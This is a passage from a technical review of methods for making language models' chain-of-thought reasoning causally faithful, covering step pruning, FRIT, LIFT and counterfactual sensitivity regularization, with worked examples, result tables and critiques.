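Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did run such an experiment, though with ordinary fine-tuning and no selection of traces. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, commonsense reading questions or GSM8K, and tested every version on all three types. Only the GSM8K training examples contained reasoning. The researchers then cut the models' traces after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps and counted how often the answer stayed the same. On average, fine-tuning made answers less dependent on the trace, especially in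 smaller models trained on tasks that need little reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K with written reasoning also fell for all three models. These results conflict with Llama's gain from answer-only training, perhaps because Lobo and colleagues counted matching answers rather than using probabilities.

So fine-tuning may itself reduce the answer's dependence on the reasoning, and a method for increasing that dependence has to overcome this. Selecting traces is probably not enough, because every training example still pairs a question with one trace and one answer. A model can therefore learn to predict the answer from the question alone, a shortcut that FRODO's counterfactual loss removes. Another weakness of keeping only the top-scoring questions is that this may mostly select questions that are difficult for the model.

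Ley and colleagues also tried two methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. Putting high-scoring traces in the prompt as examples often raised the score a little and lowered accuracy. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the largest gain was from 0.04 to 0.11, while accuracy fell from 90% to 82%. For the second method, they searched Llama for attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) whose activity predicted a high score, and shifted the activity of the best few while the model ran. The score hardly improved, accuracy fell, and the most useful heads differed between benchmarks.

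In an October talk, *The (Un)Reliability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Agarwal (2024) concluded that no existing technique improves faithfulness "in a purely data-driven approach". The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the team did not try preference training or reinforcement learning, and none of its fine-tuning examples contained a damaged reasoning trace.

### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

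Yu and colleagues score single steps, using a quantity from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Let $S$ be a trace with steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and let $y$ be the correct answer. Someone replaces step $s_t$ with a different step $\bar{s}_t$, and the model writes new later steps, which gives the altered trace $S'$. If $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ are the answers after the two traces, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of the step is

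$$\text{PNS}(s_t) = P(A_S = y,\; A_{S'} \neq y).$$

The original trace has to be sufficient for the correct answer, and the step has to be necessary, meaning the answer is wrong without it.

This probability is difficult to estimate, because it concerns what one model would have done under two different traces in the same circumstances. Yu and colleagues simplify it by considering only traces that always lead to the correct answer. The condition $A_S = y$ is then certain, which leaves

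$$\text{PNS}(s_t) = 1 - P(A_{S'} = y).$$

If the altered trace still leads to the correct answer 30% of the time, the step has a PNS of 0.7. For traces that sometimes fail, the researchers also assume monotonicity, meaning that replacing a correct step with an incorrect one never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The PNS is then the probability of a correct answer with the original step minus the probability with the incorrect one.

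### Pruning a trace

The procedure starts by checking whether the trace gives the correct answer, and it prunes only traces that do. It then goes through the steps in order. For each one, a model receives the question and the steps before it, writes something different in its place, and continues to an answer. The instructions tell it not to repeat the content of the original step. It does this $k$ times, and a second model, the validator $V$, rates each result $\bar{S}^{(i)}$ for coherence and sound logic as well as for the answer. The estimate is

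$$\text{PNS}(s_t) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V\big(\bar{S}^{(i)}\big),$$

and the procedure drops the step if this falls below a threshold $\alpha$.

The formal definition of necessity replaces a step with an incorrect one, but in practice the model can write a correct alternative. A low score therefore means the model can reach the answer through different reasoning.

Suppose the model solves the baker's problem with an extra line that checks its work. The table uses invented numbers, with ten continuations per step and a threshold of 0.5.

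| Step | Valid continuations without it | PNS | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six trays of 8 rolls make 48 rolls. | 8 of 10 | 0.2 | drop |
| 2. Without the 3 burnt ones, 48 − 3 = 45 rolls remain. | 3 of 10 | 0.7 | keep |
| 3. Each bag holds 45 ÷ 5 = 9 rolls. | 4 of 10 | 0.6 | keep |
| 4. Check: 5 bags of 9 rolls use all 45. | 10 of 10 | 0 | drop |
| 5. A bag costs 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. | 0 of 10 | 1 | keep |

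Without step 1, the model usually writes 6 × 8 − 3 = 45 in one line, so the step scores low. Without step 4, it goes straight to the price. The pruned trace has three steps and still ends in 18, but it now begins with "48 − 3" and no longer explains where the 48 came from, which a reader might need even though a capable model doesn't.

Pruning also tends to remove checks like step 4. A check matters most when an earlier step is wrong, and this procedure prunes only traces that reached the correct answer.

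### Shorter traces

Yu and colleagues pruned traces from several Qwen and DeepSeek models on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and AIME (an American mathematics contest). They report lengths in "tokens" but split the text at spaces, so their figures are closer to word counts. For Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct on GSM8K, the average trace shrank from 114 words to 27 and from 8.1 steps to 2.0. Traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shrank from 829 words to 215 on MATH-500 and from 3,053 to 1,639 on AIME. Qwen's AIME traces only shrank from 531 words to 523, perhaps because few of its answers there were correct.

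Accuracy rose after pruning in nearly every setting, for example from 90% to 97% for Qwen on GSM8K. Because the procedure uses the known correct answers, these figures measure only the accuracy of the traces it produced and do not predict how a model would do on new questions. The average PNS of the remaining steps also rose, which is almost inevitable when low-scoring steps are dropped.

To test pruning on new questions, the researchers put three worked examples in a model's prompt, each showing the original solution next to the pruned one, and told the model to leave out unnecessary steps. DeepSeek-V3's solutions to MATH-500 shrank from 599 words to 137, and its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 96.2%. A prompt that limited each step to five words cut the solutions to 31 words, but accuracy fell to 55.6%. But with the pruned examples, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy on the same benchmark fell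 from 84.0% to 81.2%.

### Fine-tuning on pruned traces

For SFT, Yu and colleagues used 1,229 pruned traces from mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions. They checked every trace by hand, which may have caught gaps like the missing 48. They trained three small reasoning models on the pruned traces. For each model, the table gives results for the original version, a version trained on the same traces before pruning, and the version trained on the pruned traces, in that order.

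| Model | Benchmark | Words per trace | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | CommonsenseQA | 751 / 1,271 / 740 | 37.6 / 43.2 / 47.2 |
| | GSM8K | 332 / 621 / 328 | 77.9 / 83.4 / 84.2 |
| | MATH-500 | 1,442 / 1,457 / 912 | 76.4 / 81.6 / 78.2 |
| | AIME 2025 | 4,002 / 3,796 / 2,948 | 23.3 / 20.0 / 23.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | CommonsenseQA | 647 / 612 / 601 | 41.3 / 40.8 / 47.2 |
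| | GSM8K | 716 / 605 / 395 | 87.5 / 86.1 / 86.2 |
| | MATH-500 | 1,325 / 1,446 / 1,041 | 84.6 / 82.8 / 91.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 4,897 / 5,710 / 2,015 | 20.0 / 16.7 / 20.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | CommonsenseQA | 936 / 950 / 920 | 72.4 / 66.4 / 72.9 |
| | GSM8K | 783 / 567 / 517 | 92.6 / 89.8 / 92.4 |
| | MATH-500 | 1,744 / 2,043 / 1,031 | 85.8 / 59.8 / 86.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 6,544 / 8,298 / 4,140 | 30.0 / 23.3 / 30.0 |

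Training on pruned traces shortened the reasoning in all twelve cases. The reductions were 21% to 41% on MATH-500 and 26% to 59% on AIME 2025, but only 2% to 7% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy was higher than the original model's in seven cases, equal in three and slightly lower in two. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

The pruned traces also gave higher accuracy than the full ones in eleven of the twelve cases, although some of that lead comes from how badly the full traces worked. Phi-4-mini-reasoning lost 26 points on MATH-500 after training on the full traces. The experiment also does not show that the causal score was responsible for the improvement. Testing that would take a third training set, with traces shortened to the same length in another way, such as by summarizing them.

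Yu and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models' answers depended more on their traces, which was the purpose of the earlier study. Their score, PNS, also measures reliance differently from early answering. Early answering forces the model to answer from an unfinished trace and compares that answer with the model's own later answer, whether or not either is correct. PNS requires the correct answer and lets the model keep writing, so a step the model uses still scores near zero if the model could have solved the problem another way. The two aims may still be compatible, because cutting the text after the answer is settled should raise the early-answering score. That text lengthens the trace without making the answer depend more on it.

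## Replacing steps with irrelevant facts (FRIT and LIFT)

Swaroop and colleagues perturb a trace by replacing one step with a fact irrelevant to the question. They built two training methods on this perturbation, in successive versions of the same paper. The September 2025 version presents FRIT (Faithful Reasoning via Intervention Training), which rebuilds traces until every step matters and then trains on them with DPO. By 2026, they had replaced it with LIFT (Likelihood-based Intervention Faithfulness Training), which measures how far the answer's probability falls after a replacement and trains with a weighted form of SFT. Both methods run automatically on traces the model writes itself, so they don't need the larger model that wrote FRODO's chains.

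### Choosing and planting a fact

The facts are arithmetic equations and statements from Wikidata, a public database. An algorithm first groups them by subject, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To replace a step, the procedure finds the group whose subject is closest to the step, which keeps the replacement in the same general area. It then takes the fact in that group that resembles the step least, because that fact is unlikely to help with the question. Finally, the model rewrites the fact in the style of the original step.

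In the baker's problem, step 2 is "Without the 3 burnt ones, 48 − 3 = 45 rolls remain." The closest group would probably contain arithmetic, and the chosen fact might be 97 − 45 = 52. After rewriting, the trace might read "Without the 45 damaged ones, 97 − 45 = 52 crates remain." The arithmetic is correct but irrelevant to the baker's problem.

FRIT's rewriting prompt requires the new sentence to contradict the original step, but most of its 17 worked examples only change the topic. In one, a remark that a math class discovered what seven plus two makes becomes a remark about eight minus three. In another, a plan to analyze samples tomorrow becomes a prediction that the Moon will orbit the Earth tomorrow. An irrelevant remark could affect the answer quite differently from a contradiction, because it gives the model nothing to use rather than something false to follow.

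Even when the planted sentence matches the model's style, the model would rarely have written it at that point. Such sentences had little effect in the experiments by Macar and colleagues, so a planted fact may leave the answer unchanged even when the original step was important.

### FRIT

FRIT tests a step by replacing it with an irrelevant fact and having the model regenerate the rest of the trace and give an answer. If the answer differs from the original, the step counts as causally important; otherwise it does not. FRIT rebuilds the trace until every step passes this test.

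These traces become the preferred responses for DPO. Each rejected response reaches the same answer through reasoning that does not meet the standard. If the answers differed, the model could reduce the DPO loss by learning to favor one answer, without reasoning differently.

Like pruning, the requirement that every step matter works against lines that only check the arithmetic.

A step's importance also depends on the model. Once DPO changes the parameters, a step that used to affect the answer may stop doing so, and the labels on the training pairs become out of date. Swaroop and colleagues call this faithfulness drift. To limit it, FRIT repeats the cycle of generating pairs and training on them, for three iterations in the published runs. These took about 24 hours for Qwen3-8B and 10 hours for Mistral-7B on four high-end GPUs. Training on existing pairs takes only 10 to 15 minutes on two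 of these GPUs, so almost all of the time is spent generating and testing traces.

FRIT's gains were small. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's faithfulness score rose from 63.2% to 66.6%, and its accuracy rose by 7.6 points. Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score went from 32.9% to 33.6%, a change within the margin of error. Its starting score was much lower than Mistral-7B's, perhaps because Qwen3-8B is the stronger model and more often recovers after a planted fact, which the test counts as unfaithful.

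The accuracy gain is larger than the faithfulness gain, and its cause is unclear because the two responses in a pair end in the same answer. Mistral-7B-v0.1 may have improved because it had no training in following instructions, so it had the most to gain from examples of complete, well-formatted solutions. Swaroop and colleagues used an instruction-trained Mistral model for LIFT, so the Mistral figures for the two methods are not comparable.

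### How LIFT scores a step

LIFT replaces the yes-or-no test with a score, which is how much the original answer's log-probability drops after the model regenerates the steps following the planted fact. LIFT keeps an altered trace for training only if its score is between 0.5 and 8. According to Swaroop and colleagues, traces that score below 0.5 typically ignore or correct the planted fact, and those above 8 are typically incoherent.

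Suppose the model gives 18 a probability of 0.95 after the original trace about the baker, and then regenerates the trace from "52 crates remain". If it divides 52 by 5 and gets 20.80 dollars, the probability of 18 might fall to 0.002. The score is $\ln(0.95/0.002) = \ln 475 \approx 6.16$, so the original answer has become 475 times less likely. LIFT rescales the scores it keeps to weights between 0.05 and 1. If the rescaling is linear across the permitted range, this trace gets a weight of $0.05 + 0.95 \times (6.16 - 0.5)/7.5 \approx 0.77$. The table compares this trace with three other possible continuations, all with invented probabilities.

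| Continuation after the planted fact | Probability of "18" | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 3 from 48 again and answers 18 | 0.90 | 0.05 | discarded |
| Loses track and gives several possible prices | 0.30 | 1.15 | kept, weight 0.13 |
| Uses the 52 and arrives at 20.80 | 0.002 | 6.16 | kept, weight 0.77 |
| Uses the 52 and states 20.80 as the final price several times | 0.00001 | 11.46 | discarded |

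The last row shows a weakness of the upper limit. With a starting probability of 0.95, a score above 8 means that the probability of 18 has fallen below about 0.0003. Either nonsense or a coherent argument that leads firmly to another answer can cause this, so the limit may remove some of the clearest cases where the answer follows from the reasoning.

The score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model writes. Higher values make improbable words more likely. Swaroop and colleagues generated the Qwen models' original traces at a temperature of 0.5 and the continuations after a planted fact at 1.6. For Mistral, the temperatures were 0.1 and 0.2. They raised the temperature so that the model would explore new directions instead of returning to its original answer. At 1.6, however, a model may stray from its original reasoning even without a planted fact. As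 a control, regenerating from the original step at the same temperature would show how much of the score comes from randomness alone.

### Which tokens the model learns from

The training text is the altered trace, so plain SFT would teach the model to write irrelevant facts in the middle of its solutions. LIFT prevents this by weighting each token separately in the loss. The table shows these weights for the trace that ends in 20.80, with an answer weight $\eta$ of 1.8, one of the values used for GSM8K.

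| Part of the text | Weight | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning before the planted fact | 0 | 0 |
| The planted fact | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning after the planted fact | $w$ | 0.77 |
| The answer | $\eta w$ | 1.38 |

A token with zero weight still affects training because the model reads it as context, but the model doesn't learn to write it. The model therefore learns to follow "52 crates remain" with the division by 5, without becoming more likely to mention crates itself.

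The loss for one example is a weighted average,

$$\frac{\sum_t \omega_t \ell_t}{\sum_t \omega_t},$$

where $\omega_t$ is the weight of token $t$ and $\ell_t$ is its ordinary SFT loss. In this formula, $w$ cancels out. Every nonzero weight in an example is either $w$ or $\eta w$, so doubling $w$ doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction alike. An example with a weight of 0.77 therefore counts exactly as much as one with a weight of 0.13. Swaroop and colleagues describe the weights as giving priority to high-scoring examples, but as printed, the formula does not do this. The score still matters in two places. It determines which traces pass the filter, and it determines which ones end with an answer.

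LIFT adds the dataset's correct answer only if $w$ reaches a threshold. But the planted fact disrupted the highest-scoring traces most, so their reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. In the example, the model would learn to write that a bag costs 20.80 dollars and then to answer 18. FRODO's counterfactual loss instead rewards whichever answer the altered chain supports. LIFT's answer tokens seem to teach the model to disregard its reasoning when that reasoning is wrong, which helps accuracy but works against causal dependence. Any increase in dependence has to come from the reasoning tokens. The answer weight $\eta$ controls the balance between reasoning and answer tokens, and the researchers set it by hand, at values from 0.4 to 3.0 depending on the model and dataset.

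The second part of the loss is a Kullback–Leibler term, which penalizes the model when its predictions for each token differ from those of a frozen copy made before training. It uses the same token weights, and a constant $\beta$ sets its strength (0.8 for Mistral and 2.0 for the Qwen models). Because the question and the early steps have zero weight, the term limits changes only on text that follows a planted fact, and does not directly limit changes to ordinary solutions.

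### Self-correction

LIFT's training examples all continue from an irrelevant sentence, and the filter has removed most of those in which the model identified the problem and recovered. LIFT therefore trains the model to continue from a bad step, with few examples of going back to fix one. This should make self-correction less likely, at least after the kind of sentence LIFT inserts. The Kullback–Leibler term and the correct answers at the end of some traces work against this effect, but neither gives the model an example of catching the error.

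*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) also starts from a trace that contains a wrong step, but it uses DPO to make the model prefer a continuation that flags the error and replaces the step. The rejected continuation carries on from the error, which is roughly what LIFT rewards. The researchers tested this on seven models, after a first stage of DPO on individual steps. Averaged over four mathematics and science benchmarks, all seven models improved modestly, by 0.1 to 2.3 points over the first stage alone.

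Other researchers treat recovery as a strength. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, perturbed the traces of nine reasoning models on 600 competition problems that all nine had solved. One perturbation replaced a step with a random Wikipedia paragraph, and another inserted a false mathematical claim. The models continued eight times from each altered trace, and a model counted as robust on a problem if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Robustness was nearly perfect in most cases, though lower for small models and for perturbations early in the trace. The models often recovered through expressions of doubt such as "wait", and recovery could more than triple the length of the trace.

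Most of these continuations would count as unfaithful under LIFT's measure, as GPT-4's corrections did under the indirect effect. Training to raise the regenerated score can therefore make the answer rely more on the reasoning, or just make the model worse at handling interruptions.

Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that the second effect is real. In *CRoS*, Yu and colleagues found that rewarding models for changing their answers after inserted errors cut the share of traces with self-correction from 18% to 12%, compared with an outcome reward. LIFT uses a different training method, so the size of the effect may differ.

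### Dependence after training

Swaroop and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LIFT on 1,000 questions per model, drawn from six datasets. They tested the models on held-out questions from three of those datasets, GSM8K, SVAMP and StrategyQA, so the results do not show whether the gains extend to unfamiliar kinds of task. All three scores in the table are drops in log-probability, and "static" means that the steps after the planted fact stay fixed. Each cell gives the baseline's score, then the LIFT model's.

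| Model | Benchmark | Regenerated | Static | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.10 → 1.63 | 3.95 → 5.32 |
| | SVAMP | 1.04 → 2.01 | 2.05 → 2.82 | 2.91 → 4.55 |
| | StrategyQA | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.43 → 0.75 | 3.47 → 4.66 |
| | SVAMP | 0.54 → 0.98 | 0.36 → 0.89 | 1.93 → 3.95 |
| | StrategyQA | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.35 |
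| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.71 | 2.54 → 3.87 |
| | SVAMP | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.37 → 0.83 | 1.54 → 3.16 |
| | StrategyQA | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.15 → 0.48 |

Every score rose. The reported increases in the regenerated score range from 48% to 1,722%, but the largest percentages come from StrategyQA, where the baseline scores were close to zero. The 1,722% increase is Qwen3-4B's rise from 0.03 to 0.58. A score of 0.58 means that a planted fact makes the original answer only about 1.8 times less likely, as when its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.53.

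LIFT also uses the regenerated score to choose its training data, so a gain there is the least surprising. Truncation is a better check because it involves no planted text. A model that had only become worse at recovering from strange sentences would not be expected to score higher on it. On GSM8K, truncation made the original answer about 106 times less likely for the LIFT version of Qwen3-8B, compared with 32 times for the baseline, and about 204 times less likely for the LIFT version of Mistral, compared with 52 times for its baseline. These results are the best evidence that LIFT does more than weaken self-correction. However, the truncation score would also rise if training made a model worse at finishing a calculation it had not written out.

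The table doesn't show how much of this improvement comes from LIFT, because it has no scores for the original models. The results section compares LIFT with "the base model", which suggests the original model, but according to the description of the experiments, the baseline is a version that Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,000 questions with final answers and no reasoning. This fine-tuning could have made the baseline rely less on its reasoning, since Lobo and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning tended to have this effect. Part of the gap would then come from a weaker baseline. The opposite is also possible, since answer-only training raised Llama's early-answering score on LogiQA in experiments by Ley and colleagues.

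### The claim of unchanged accuracy

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between the baseline and the LIFT models when both write out their reasoning. The table gives the accuracies in percent, with the reported margins of error (two standard errors). The last column shows the baseline's accuracy without written reasoning.

| Model | Benchmark | Baseline | LIFT | Baseline, no reasoning |
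|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 50 ± 5 | 41 ± 2 | 8 |
| | SVAMP | 70 ± 4 | 69 ± 2 | 49 |
| | StrategyQA | 77 ± 4 | 84 ± 2 | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 90 ± 3 | 87 ± 2 | 17 |
| | SVAMP | 97 ± 2 | 95 ± 1 | 68 |
| | StrategyQA | 87 ± 3 | 91 ± 1 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 90 ± 3 | 90 ± 1 | 33 |
| | SVAMP | 93 ± 2 | 93 ± 1 | 70 |
| | StrategyQA | 87 ± 3 | 86 ± 2 | 57 |

The claim holds for most of the table but not for Mistral on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 50% to 41%. The baseline's range of 45% to 55% does not overlap the LIFT model's range of 39% to 43%. The LIFT margins look too narrow, since an accuracy of 41% on 480 questions should have a margin of about 4.5 points, not 2. Even with the wider margin, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1 time in 200, based on a standard comparison of two proportions. Mistral's 7-point gain on StrategyQA would be about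 as unlikely to arise by chance, so LIFT seems to have changed this model's accuracy in both directions.

Accuracy fell by about half a point on average over the nine comparisons. But Mistral lost accuracy on GSM8K, the benchmark where written reasoning helps it most, raising the baseline from 8% to 50%. That is a poor sign for a method meant to strengthen the link between reasoning and answers. Mistral gained on StrategyQA, where its baseline already answered 72% of the questions correctly without reasoning. The Qwen3-8B baseline scored 40% on StrategyQA without reasoning, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions and suggests that the automatic scoring missed some of its answers.

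The baseline affects the accuracy comparison too. If training on answers alone lowered accuracy on GSM8K, as fine-tuning did in Lobo and colleagues' experiments, the original models would have been more accurate than the baselines, and LIFT would have reduced accuracy by more than the table shows.

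## Penalizing answers that survive an edited step (counterfactual sensitivity regularization)

Counterfactual sensitivity regularization (CSR) runs a perturbation test during training and adds the result to the loss, whereas LIFT runs its test before training and builds a dataset from the results. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, change one operator in a trace the model has just written, for example from a minus sign to a plus sign, and penalize the model if its answer stays the same. CSR does not need a larger model to write incorrect chains, as FRODO does, or preference pairs, as FRIT does.

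The paper has three versions. The first two date from September 2025, and the third, from January 2026, is retitled *Causal Consistency Regularization*. The basic loss comes from the first version, and the second adds safeguards and most of the detailed results.

### The objective

For each question $q$, the model writes a trace $r$ and an answer. The task loss rewards the correct answer $y$, as in SFT:

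$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = -\log p(y \mid q, r).$$

A program then edits the trace to produce $r'$, and the model computes a new distribution over answers from $q$ and $r'$. The regularizer is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and a constant $\lambda$ sets its weight in the total:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSR}} = -\sum_a p(a \mid q, r)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid q, r)}{p(a \mid q, r')}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSR}}.$$

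Because of the minus sign, training reduces the loss by pushing the two distributions apart. Shihab and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 and chose 0.5.

The answer distribution covers different tokens for different tasks. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, it covers only the tokens for yes, no and maybe. On GSM8K it covers number tokens, and for programming problems it covers the model's whole vocabulary.

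### Swapping one operator

In the first version, the program uses text-matching rules to find operators, picks one at random and replaces it with its counterpart. In arithmetic, it swaps plus with minus and multiplication with division. It swaps "is" with "is not" in PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about fictional entities, and "pickup" with "putdown" in Blocks World, a planning task about stacking blocks.

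The edit leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, including the result of the altered calculation. In the paper's example, Sarah has 12 apples and gives away 4, and the line "12 − 4 = 8" becomes "12 + 4 = 8". The authors expect a faithful model to react to this contradiction.

However, a model can rely completely on its trace and still fail this test. In the baker's problem, the edit turns step 2 into "48 + 3 = 45", but step 3 still divides 45 by 5 and step 4 still ends in 18 dollars. A model that reads its answer from the last step outputs 18, and CSR penalizes it. To avoid the penalty, the model has to detect the contradiction in step 2 and change its answer even though the later steps still lead to 18. CSR therefore trains sensitivity to inconsistencies, which only partly overlaps with causal dependence.

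### Two answer distributions

Suppose that after the original trace, the model gives 18 a probability of 0.95, 20.40 a probability of 0.01 and all other answers together 0.04. The answer 20.40 is what the edited operator implies, since 48 + 3 = 51 rolls would make 10.2 rolls per bag. If the model largely ignores the edit, the probabilities might become 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The divergence is then

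$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.05} + 0.04 \ln\frac{0.04}{0.05} \approx 0.026.$$

The task loss is $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.051$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the total is about 0.04. The table compares this case with three others. The probabilities are invented, and all other answers are grouped into one category.

| Response to the edited trace | 18 | 20.40 | Other answers | Divergence | Total loss |
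|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the edit | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Recalculates with the plus sign | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.37 | −0.64 |
| Loses track | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.35 | −0.62 |
| Recalculates and almost rules out 18 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.399 | 6.38 | −3.14 |

### Why divergence can reward instability

A model that recalculates its answer after the edit and a model that becomes confused have almost the same loss, because the divergence depends mainly on how improbable the original answer has become and hardly at all on what replaces it. A model could therefore satisfy the regularizer by becoming confused whenever a trace looks odd.

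*SCOTT* (2023), an earlier method, avoids this by specifying the new answer. A teacher model receives a randomly chosen wrong answer and writes a chain that supports it. A student model then learns to give that answer after that chain, much as in FRODO's counterfactual loss. If 20.40 were the target in the table, the loss would be 0.51 for the model that recalculates and 3.00 for the one that loses track. But this approach needs a chain that clearly leads to a particular answer, and a trace that contains "48 + 3 = 45" and still ends in 18 does not. *SCOTT* also starts each example with a keyword that marks the chain as factual or counterfactual, so the student might learn to follow a chain closely only when it sees the counterfactual keyword.

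The divergence also has no upper limit. In the last row of the table, the model's answer has already changed, but pushing the probability of 18 toward zero reduces the loss much further. FRODO's margin stops this once the gap is wide enough, and LIFT discards traces whose scores are too high.

Shihab and colleagues found training stable and suggest two reasons, the task loss and the small size of the edits. The task loss does stop the model from giving up on the original questions entirely, but it only weakly offsets the regularizer. Suppose a model gave 18 a probability of 0.60 after the original trace and 0.001 after the edited one. Its total loss would be about −1.38, lower than the −0.64 of the model that gives 18 a probability of 0.95 and recalculates. With these numbers, a model can lower its total loss more by becoming much less confident in the correct answer than by reacting moderately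 to the edit.

To detect oversensitivity, the authors use a Semantic Invariance Score, which measures how often the answer stays the same when the trace is paraphrased. The score is not part of the loss in the first version, so it can reveal brittleness but not prevent it.

The second version adds a verifier, which checks whether reasoning is valid. The regularizer applies only if the verifier accepts the original trace and rejects the edited one. If the edit changed "45 + 0" to "45 − 0", for example, a good verifier would accept both versions, so the regularizer would not push the model to change its answer. The verifier also prevents the model from being penalized for keeping its answer when the original trace was already wrong. It does not determine what the model should answer after a damaging edit, so it would not distinguish a model that recalculated its answer from one that the edit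 confused.

### The learned editor

The second version also replaces random swaps with a learned editor, because a model can exploit simple random edits. For example, it could change its answer whenever an operator doesn't match its result, as in "12 + 4 = 8", without using the reasoning as a whole.

The editor is a small neural network with six layers. It reads the question and the trace and proposes edits. It learns through REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that samples actions, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward for an edit is

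$$r_{\text{validity}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{impact}} - 0.05\,|a|,$$

where $r_{\text{validity}}$ is 1 if the edit turns a valid trace into an invalid one and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{impact}}$ is the divergence between the two answer distributions, and $|a|$ is the length of the edit. An invalidating edit of length 1 that produces a divergence of 0.026 earns about 0.95. If the divergence is 1.37, it earns about 1.09.

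The authors say that the editor creates "challenging counterfactuals", but the impact term seems to work against this. CSR trains the model to increase the divergence, and the impact term also rewards the editor for increasing it. This favors edits the model already responds to. An editor meant to find the model's weaknesses would instead be rewarded for invalid traces that leave the answer unchanged. The effect is probably small, because the divergence would have to reach 10 for the impact term to count as much as validity.

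In mathematics problems, 72% of the editor's changes fell in the last 30% of the reasoning steps, where mistakes affect the conclusion most directly. This may teach the model to depend more on the end of a trace than on its beginning. In questions that combine facts from several documents, 65% of the editor's name changes replaced the person or thing that connects the documents, compared with 35% for random edits.

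The editor can also make up to three changes in sequence. It might replace a name and then adjust the following sentence to match, producing a coherent but false chain. This partly answers the objection about the baker's problem, because the later steps no longer contradict the edit, so a changed answer is more likely to follow from the altered reasoning.

### Reported results

The authors' main measure is Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity (COS), the percentage of correctly answered questions for which an edit to the trace changes the answer. Each question is scored yes or no, and the edits are the same type that CSR uses in training. The table shows results from the second version, with accuracy first and COS second, both in percent. The GSM8K and HotpotQA results are for Llama-2-13B. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document. A process reward model scores individual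 reasoning steps.

| Benchmark | Standard fine-tuning | Process reward model | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3 / 22.4 | 81.7 / 52.3 | 80.5 / 85.1 |
| HotpotQA | 78.1 / 25.1 | 78.4 / 49.8 | 77.2 / 84.6 |
| PubMedQA | 70.8 / 28.7 | 71.8 / 41.4 | 70.1 / 67.3 |

CSR raised COS by 63, 60 and 39 points over standard fine-tuning, while accuracy fell by less than one point in each case. In the first version, which tested GSM8K, PrOntoQA and Blocks World, COS rose by 64 to 67 points and accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Many of these small drops would be within the variation between training runs, but accuracy fell in all six comparisons.

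The paraphrase results are harder to explain. In the first version, the model with standard fine-tuning changed its answer on GSM8K about as often after its reasoning was paraphrased (21.8%) as after an operator was swapped (21.3%). After CSR, the figures were 7.5% and 88.6%. If these figures are right, CSR made the model much steadier under paraphrasing, even though the first version's loss has no term that rewards steadiness. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and may have garbled some of the arithmetic, which would account for part of the baseline's instability.

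Results were weaker outside mathematics and logic. On Natural Questions, where the model retrieved relevant passages before answering real search queries, CSR raised COS by 16.6 points. The edits there changed references to the passages or phrases such as "according to" and "because", which are harder to alter in a way that clearly invalidates an argument. On PubMedQA, COS was 67.3% when people identified the operators and 58.9% when an automatic system did.

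When Shihab and colleagues lowered the verifier's precision on GSM8K from 94.2% to 61.3%, COS fell from 85.1% to 71.8%. They present this as robustness, but COS only measures whether answers change, so it would not detect a model that had learned to change its answer after harmless edits too. The paraphrase score for the same models would be a better test of how a poor verifier affects training.

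### Changes between versions and reliability

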